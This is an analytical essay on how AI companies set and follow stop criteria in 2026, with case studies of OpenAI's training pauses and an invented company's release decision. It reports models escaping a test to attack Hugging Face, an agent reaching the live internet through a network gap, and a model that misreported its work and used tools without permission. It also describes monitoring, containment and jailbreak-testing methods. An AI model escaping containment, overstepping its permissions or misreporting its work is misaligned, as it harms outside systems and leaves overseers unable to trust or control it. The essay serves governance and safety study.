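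The filters against misuse target tricks that reliably unlock long sequences of weapons instructions, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If the weights took up a terabyte and a thief could send out only a megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, giving Anthropic time to notice.

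Anthropic called the extra computing for the filters "moderate", without giving a figure, and expected the filters to block some harmless questions. It also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic followed its own written rule in this case, but this was a fairly easy test because following the rule didn't require it to delay anything.

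### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, still unreleased, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the July incident, the company halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also stopped any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Smaller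 training runs and product work continued.

OpenAI gives both the incident and Astra as reasons, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The dates suggest that the incident mattered more for the two-week pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the first halt in July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. If that is right, the threshold can't have started the pause, although it explains the restrictions on Astra. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's framework required it to slow development of Astra until the right safeguards were in place.

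### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A premortem might have helped, because OpenAI decided not to monitor the model based on an assumption about its ability that someone could have questioned.

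The new system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

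This stop criterion is much better than most in the safety frameworks. It specifies a deadline, an action and the people who must act, and uncertainty leads to a pause. Its main weakness is speed, since a model could keep working for an hour if each step took the full 30 minutes. Frequent false alarms would also tempt tired staff to dismiss a real one, so the company should check a sample of dismissed alerts.

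OpenAI estimates that running a model with monitoring takes about 20 percent more computing than running it without. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" would be right only if OpenAI monitored everything. If monitored work used 30 percent of the company's computing, monitoring would add 6 percent to the total. OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

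The cost of the pause itself is harder to estimate. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the value of the lost time.

### Releasing Astra above the threshold

On 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back. Four days later it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and that it would release the model soon. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

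OpenAI supported the decision with two comparisons between Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that used tricks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker could keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. They would also have to get past the filters and monitoring.

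The second comparison used tests modelled on the July incident, which tempted a model to attack off-limits systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so it is unclear how strong the evidence from Astra's result is. If there were 100 independent tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or higher if it recognised some of them as tests.

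OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may slow or stop other users' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not prevent the release, as its framework allows. Under a stricter rule that OpenAI described in February 2025, it could have continued developing the model only if safeguards reduced the risk to "high" or below. By September 2026, it only had to judge that the safeguards were sufficient. The announcement mentions outside attackers but includes no outside group's assessment of that judgement.

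### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case had rested on two assumptions: the model had no way to reach the live internet, and monitoring would catch it if it ever got through.

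The first assumption was false, but the second was true. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, while its public products kept running.

Stopping the one run fits the 30-minute rule from August. The wider pause is harder to classify because OpenAI had written down the assumption but has not said whether it had also written down a response in case it failed. The wider pause was sensible either way, because if other runs relied on the same restrictions, their safety cases had also lost that support.

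OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to have people attack the system again to look for other gaps. Staff can check the first condition, but the second only requires that the attacks take place, so OpenAI could have met it even if the attackers had found something worrying. A stronger version would specify how long the attackers must try and which findings would extend the pause. OpenAI was even vaguer in public, saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

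OpenAI later reported that the pause ended on 1 October. The company chose not to restart the affected run, so it lost whatever part of that run it could not reuse. It planned a new run with more training against such behaviour, although the original had already penalised attempts to escape.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For problems that don't trigger an automatic stop, most of the delay will come from people deciding whether to give the order.

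### The release OpenAI called off

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

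Zeff says the release was scrapped, while Beaumont (2026) calls it delayed in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Beaumont quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither Zeff nor Beaumont explains what the bar was or when OpenAI set it. A suitable criterion would be easy to write in advance. For example, it could require that a new model not misreport its work more often than the model it replaces, or more often than a fixed limit.

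This case is the clearest no-go decision of the five, since OpenAI cancelled a planned release of a more capable model. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects outside researchers' views on the cancelled release, not the pause in training. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see" and wanted enforceable regulation.

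Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports having a minimum standard but doesn't help much in setting it, because engineers can estimate how often brakes fail and what happens when they do. Baronchelli acknowledges that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

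### Thresholds and incidents

Thresholds mostly led the companies to add safeguards, while incidents led OpenAI to stop training. This difference makes sense because a company with a threshold knows in advance which safeguards it will need and can build them before the model is ready. An incident shows that safeguards the company already relies on don't work, and until staff know why, they can't be sure that similar safeguards elsewhere work.

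But if a company waits for an incident to reveal a problem, people may be harmed first. By the time OpenAI stopped in July, outsiders had already suffered a break-in. The September incident gave the company much the same kind of warning but seems to have hurt nobody. A company can get more warnings like the September one by writing small failures into its stop criteria, as OpenAI partly did in August with its 30-minute rule.

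The failures of the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff that summer were also an early warning. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI restored limited access only after building tests based on those failures. This is a useful condition for any restart because the company has to show that it would now catch the problem it missed.

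The US government prompted some delays. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that in June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers cleared by the government, at the Trump administration's request. The security news site teiss reports that the government also ordered Anthropic that month to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. These cases show that a government can hold back a model quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether companies follow their own criteria.

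A year earlier, OpenAI had postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests, though no threshold or incident had forced the delay. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), Sam Altman's reason was that the company would not be able to undo the release.

### When nothing stopped

The July incident may mean that OpenAI had missed a threshold. Under its framework, a model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The models that broke into Hugging Face arguably came close to this. Yet OpenAI had rated none of its models before Astra above "High", and it wasn't monitoring the one that escaped. OpenAI could reply that the targets were not well protected enough, or that the test had given the models more than a general goal. It had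 not published the models' instructions when Forlini wrote in August, so outsiders could not judge.

Anthropic also had incidents that summer. 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real systems, and that two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Axios explains that the models had not technically escaped because they had accidentally received internet access. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

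Anthropic may have been right, since a mistaken setting is easier to fix than a model that breaks out. But a mistaken setting also means the tests were not isolated as assumed, and OpenAI stopped in September over a similar failed assumption. 北京商报, without naming a source, reports that Anthropic froze part of its training setup and suspended non-essential training. If the report is correct, the two companies acted more alike than their public statements suggested.

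In February, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, so no written criterion required it to stop. For the same reason, it could announce in November that it had met its automated-research threshold and carry on. A company with few stop criteria will rarely break one, so counting broken promises would make companies look more reliable the less they had committed to.

### Few cases, mostly from the companies

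Companies choose much of what outsiders learn about these decisions. Suppose a company's models meet its criteria for stopping 20 times, and it stops in five of those cases. If it reports 90 percent of the stops and 10 percent of the failures to stop, outsiders will hear of an average of 4.5 stops and 1.5 failures. The company will seem to obey its criteria 75 percent of the time, though it actually does so 25 percent of the time. Victims and outside researchers can correct this impression only for incidents that reach the outside world.

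Pausing can also serve a company's interests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner saw the pause as a positive sign, and argued that a company should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period. Freedman expects the length of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure. The pauses so far have been too short to show what OpenAI would do if meeting its standard took a year.

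Nobody can tell how much harm the pauses prevented. The first pause clearly did not make OpenAI's training environments secure, since a model got past the restrictions again in September. Forlini reports that OpenAI had missed months of warning signs before the July incident, but in September it had an alarm within 15 minutes. The company's monitoring had improved more than its containment, at least for the kind of escape it already knew about.

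## A release decision worked through with numbers

Ostrey is an invented AI company, and its figures are invented too. It wants to release a model that can write code and run it on customers' systems. The model can work for hours without supervision, so it could do a lot of damage before anyone looks at its output.

Ostrey's leaders define two kinds of bad event. A serious incident is any use of the model that damages someone's systems or steals their data. A failure is a serious incident that shuts down something many people depend on, such as a hospital network, and that nobody can quickly repair. They value a good release at B = 1 and the loss from a failure at H = 199. Under the break-even rule, B/(B + H), they should release the model only if the chance of failure is below 1/200, or 0.5 percent.

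### Six causes and three assumptions

On 22 February, twelve people hold a premortem and keep six causes of failure. Each cause contradicts something the release plan takes for granted.

| Why the release failed | Assumption that was false |
|---|---|
| Alerts about a break-in waited all weekend in a queue that nobody read | Monitoring catches serious misuse within a day |
| Attackers spread their work over 40 accounts, and the monitoring checked each account separately | Monitoring catches serious misuse within a day |
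| Testers stopped every run after an hour, but customers let the model work for two days | The tests brought out the model's full ability |
| Someone connected the model to a better debugging tool, and it began to write working attacks | The tests brought out the model's full ability |
| Users claimed to own the systems they were attacking, and the model believed them | The safeguards hold |
| A customer's file contained hidden instructions, and the model followed them | The safeguards hold |

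The last cause got only one vote, but Ostrey kept it because the voter was the only participant who had seen such an attack. Reducing six causes to three assumptions hides some differences between them. A model that detects users' lies may still follow a hidden instruction, so the safeguards test has to include both lying users and hidden instructions.

### The order of the tests

An engineer with no stake in the release estimates how likely each assumption is to be false. Ostrey then applies the ordering rule, starting with the lowest ratio of days to probability.

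| Assumption | Chance it is false | Days to test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches serious misuse within a day | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| The tests brought out the model's full ability | 20% | 4 | 20 |
| The safeguards hold | 30% | 10 | 33 |

In this order, testing takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 11.8 days. The reverse order takes 10 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 13.4 days. The saving is small, but the order doesn't depend on precise estimates. The last two tests would change places only if the safeguards had more than a 50 percent chance of failing.

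The chance that all three assumptions hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. A false assumption usually leads to repairs rather than disaster. But Ostrey has only an even chance of getting through its tests without a delay, so announcing a launch date would be unwise.

### Three stop criteria

Before the first test, Ostrey writes a criterion for each of the three assumptions, with all the parts described earlier, and some rules that apply to all three.

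> To test monitoring, security staff will start 20 serious misuses from ordinary customer accounts at 9 am on 1 March, without warning the monitoring team. If any of them is still running at 9 am on 2 March, the head of operations will postpone the release until engineers have repaired the monitoring and it has caught 20 new ones within a day. To test the model's full ability, a second team will have tried the first team's 40 break-in tasks by 6 pm on 5 March, with better tools and ten times the computing budget. If the model completes more than two tasks that it failed before, the head of research will postpone the release until Ostrey has redone its risk assessment using the new results. To test the safeguards, outside testers will have made 500 attempts by 6 pm on 19 March to get the release version to do one of 25 forbidden jobs, using methods drawn at random from a collection the release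 team has never seen. If more than five attempts succeed, the head of deployment will postpone the release until the safeguards have changed and a new team has made 500 new attempts with at most five successes. Any of the three tests counts as failed if it is late, incomplete, run on the wrong version or missed by any margin. Nobody may loosen a criterion without new information, a written reason and the signature of the chair of the safety committee, who does not work on the release and must not have seen the results.

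Ostrey's risk assessment allows slightly more than 2 percent of attacks to succeed. The test limit is lower, at five in 500, or 1 percent, because a sample can make the safeguards look better than they are. If five attacks succeed, Ostrey can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 2.1 percent. The monitoring test is weaker. Even if the team catches all 20 misuses, it could be missing one in seven overall.

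In March, the monitoring team catches all 20, the second team completes one new task, and three attacks succeed. Ostrey goes ahead with a limited release.

### What 300 organisations can show

Throughout April, 300 organisations use the model without a serious incident. By the rule of three, Ostrey can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a serious incident is below about 1 percent per organisation per month. If 10,000 organisations used the model, a 1 percent chance would still mean about 100 serious incidents a month.

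Ostrey can't compare the pilot's 1 percent directly with the tolerable 0.5 percent, because the pilot's figure is the chance that one organisation has a serious incident in a month, while the tolerable figure is the chance that the whole release leads to a failure. A larger pilot would not make them comparable. With 600 organisations and no incidents, the pilot's bound would be 0.5 percent, but that rate would still allow 50 incidents a month among 10,000 organisations.

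To connect them, Ostrey has to know how often a serious incident becomes a failure. If N organisations each have a chance r of an incident in a month, and each incident has a chance c of becoming a failure, the chance of a failure that month is roughly

N × r × c.

With 10,000 organisations and r at 1 percent, this is 100c. It stays below 0.5 percent only if fewer than one incident in 20,000 becomes a failure. Staying below 0.5 percent over a year would require fewer than one in 240,000.

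Ostrey can't establish this by counting months without a serious incident, so it needs other kinds of evidence. If it treated every serious incident as a failure, it would need six million organisation-months without one, which is 10,000 organisations for 50 years.

It could stage incidents on copies of customers' systems and see how far each one gets. Suppose these drills and past cyberattacks suggest that one incident in 20 lasts more than a day, one in 50 of those reaches a vital system, and one in 20 of those is beyond quick repair. Multiplying these gives one failure in 20,000 incidents, exactly at the limit for the first month. But attackers who look for vital systems may also prefer ones that are hard to repair. If one in four of the incidents that reach a vital system is beyond quick repair, the chance of a failure in the first month is 2.5 percent, five times what Ostrey can tolerate.

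Ostrey also has to allow for incidents it missed and for organisations it didn't choose. A second stage could admit 1,000 organisations at random from the waiting list for two months. If none had a serious incident, the bound would fall to about 0.15 percent per month, or 15 incidents a month among 10,000 organisations. Ostrey would then only have to show that fewer than one incident in 3,000 becomes a failure.

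A real staged release began with far fewer organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April to find security flaws. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. A month with no incidents at any of the 200 would give an upper bound of 1.5 percent, though only for organisations like these.

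Anthropic later widened access by limiting what users could get from its models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 became broadly available with a block on cybersecurity work that could also help attackers. Some other products run the more capable Mythos 5 in the background and give the user only a result, such as a suggested patch. Ostrey could similarly let its model write code for new customers at first and run code for them only later. This would reduce the chance of an incident, which a longer pilot would only measure.

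### A rival's launch and a narrow miss

During the pilot, customers complain that the safeguards block ordinary work, so Ostrey relaxes some filters. The March result no longer describes the version it plans to release to 10,000 organisations on 24 May. From 3 to 14 May, Ostrey repeats the safeguards test with the same limit of five.

On 11 May, a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. Three days later, Ostrey's testers report six successful attacks. On 17 May, the launch manager proposes raising the limit to ten, arguing that one extra success is just noise, that the rival has already made such attacks possible, and that every week of delay loses customers.

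The manager is right that six successes are barely distinguishable from five, but if the limit were ten, the same would be true of eleven and ten. Chance could also have made the safeguards look better than they are. The true rate could be as high as 2.4 percent after six successes, and as high as 3.4 percent after ten. Ostrey can tolerate only slightly more than 2 percent, and it set the limit at five to allow for this uncertainty.

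A rival's launch can change both B and H, because attackers and customers who can use the rival's model both gain less from Ostrey's. If the benefit and the harm both fall by half, the tolerable probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 99.5), which is still 0.5 percent. It would rise to 2 percent if the harm fell to 49 and the benefit stayed at 1. To justify using 2 percent, Ostrey would need evidence that attackers will switch to the rival's model and customers won't.

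A company can also respond to rivals without weakening its safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without protection against misuse. It gave more defenders access so they could prepare, but held back general release until it had stronger safeguards.

Ostrey knew in February that a delay would lose customers, so the third argument contains no new information. The manager had also taken part in the premortem, an exercise that Klein hoped would reduce the "damn-the-torpedoes attitude" of people who have invested too much in a project. Ostrey could have reread the list of causes before this meeting, since two of the six were about safeguards.

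### A justified revision and an unjustified one

Ostrey had already changed the same test once, for a better reason. One of the 25 forbidden jobs was to exploit a flaw in a router. On 4 May, the maker announced that it had shut down the last affected devices. The next day, before anyone had seen results, the testers' coordinator asked to replace the job with one based on a newer flaw. The chair of the safety committee approved the change, and the testers redid every attempt at the old job using the new one.

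Clinical researchers often face the same problem when they want to change a trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome it measures. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, cites a comparison of 102 Danish trials with their original plans, which found that 62 percent of the trials had changed, added or dropped a primary endpoint. Evans suggests asking where the new information came from, whether anyone had reviewed the trial's data, and who made the decision. The table applies these three questions to Ostrey's two revisions and adds a fourth.

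| Question | Replacing the router job | Raising the limit to ten |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the reason come from? | The router's maker | A rival's launch and Ostrey's own test result |
| Had the people involved seen the results? | No | Yes |
| Who would decide? | The chair of the safety committee, without seeing the results | The manager wants the release team to decide |
| Would anyone have proposed it after four successes? | Yes, because the job was out of date | No |

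*Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* counts a change as externally driven only if no data observed in the trial influenced the decision. The manager could cite the rival's launch as an external reason for the revision, but proposed the higher limit only after six attacks had succeeded.

An outsider can check the order of events, though not what the manager was thinking. This requires three dates: when Ostrey fixed the criterion, when staff first saw results, and when someone proposed the change. In the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask companies that sign it to give each update of their safety framework a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. Ostrey could do the same for each criterion and send a copy to an outside evaluator on the day of any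 change. It should also log who opens the test results and when, since a changelog alone wouldn't show who had already seen them.

The ISCHEMIA heart disease trial shows why the original rules should be public. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* reports that in January 2018, 11 months before the trial's expected end, the public registry listed five kinds of event in the primary endpoint instead of two. The full 2012 protocol, which appeared in the registry a month later, had allowed an independent panel to change the endpoint if fewer patients than expected had such events. This made the change easier to defend than it had first looked, but outsiders learned of the permission only after the investigators had used it.

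A revision is also less suspicious when it makes more work for the people proposing it than when it lets them keep their launch date. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, describes an eczema trial whose researchers learned from outside evidence that the smallest improvement that mattered was smaller than they had assumed. They redesigned the trial to detect it, which raised the number of participants needed from 200 to 303.

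Keeping to a criterion can still lead to a bad decision. In the Physicians' Health Study, aspirin seemed to prevent heart attacks, but the primary endpoint was deaths from any cause. Evans recounts that the FDA did not approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks on that evidence. Ostrey's relaxed filters may also be good enough, and the three-week delay may be unnecessary. But Ostrey can find out by running another 500 attempts, whereas it would learn nothing about the filters by raising the limit.

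### The decision record

Ostrey rejects the new limit, delays the release and records the decision on one page. The code by Samwald and colleagues calls for companies that go ahead with a release to record why the risk is acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement, and how they made the decision. A decision to delay deserves a similar record, so that people can later judge whether stopping was sensible.

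| Item | Entry for 17 May |
|---|---|
| Decision | Delay the release to 10,000 organisations. The 300 pilot organisations keep the April version. |
| Reason | Six of 500 attacks got past the relaxed safeguards. The limit is five. |
| Other assumptions | In March, monitoring caught 20 of 20 staged misuses, and the second team completed one new task (limit two). |
| Pilot result | No serious incident at 300 organisations in April. This allows up to 1% per organisation per month. |
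| Chance of failure | Three reviewers separately estimated 0.3%, 0.8% and 2% for a full release. The tolerable limit is 0.5%. |
| Main unknown | How often a serious incident becomes a failure. The head of security will run drills by 11 June. |
| Conditions for going ahead | A new team makes 500 new attempts and at most five succeed. The next stage is then 1,000 randomly chosen organisations for two months. |
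| Conditions for ending the pilot | Any failure, a serious incident that lasts more than a day, or 12 hours without anyone reading serious alerts. |
| Changes to criteria | 5 May: replaced the router job before anyone saw results. 17 May: rejected a proposal to raise the limit from five to ten. |
| Who decided | The safety committee recommended a delay, the chief executive agreed, and the board received this record the same day. |
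| Disagreement | The launch manager thinks one extra success is too small a difference to justify a delay. |
| Next review | 14 June, or earlier if the new test is complete. |

The reviewers' three estimates differ by a factor of almost seven, and the record includes all of them because an average would hide the disagreement. It also lists the recommendation separately from the decision, so that the board would be able to see if the chief executive had overruled the committee.

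### Signs that the exercise was for show

A company could fill in every line of such a record without examining the risk. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers had written it and that hardly anyone at the aircraft's base knew it existed. Officials approved it during a PowerPoint session, although it left 40 percent of the risks unresolved, including the fatal one.

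Haddon-Cave, a judge, led the official review of the accident. An extract quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people when it shouldn't.

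At an AI company, these signs should make a reader suspicious:

- Nobody can name a test result that would have stopped the release.
- The company announced the launch date before testing began and left no time for repairs.
- The people who answer alerts at night had no part in writing the criteria.
- Leaders approved the record at the meeting where they first saw it.
- Serious risks are still open, and nobody has accepted them by name.
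- The record gives an awkward error message as much space as an attack on a hospital.
- Every change to a criterion came after the results and made release easier.
- Nobody has opened the record since the launch.
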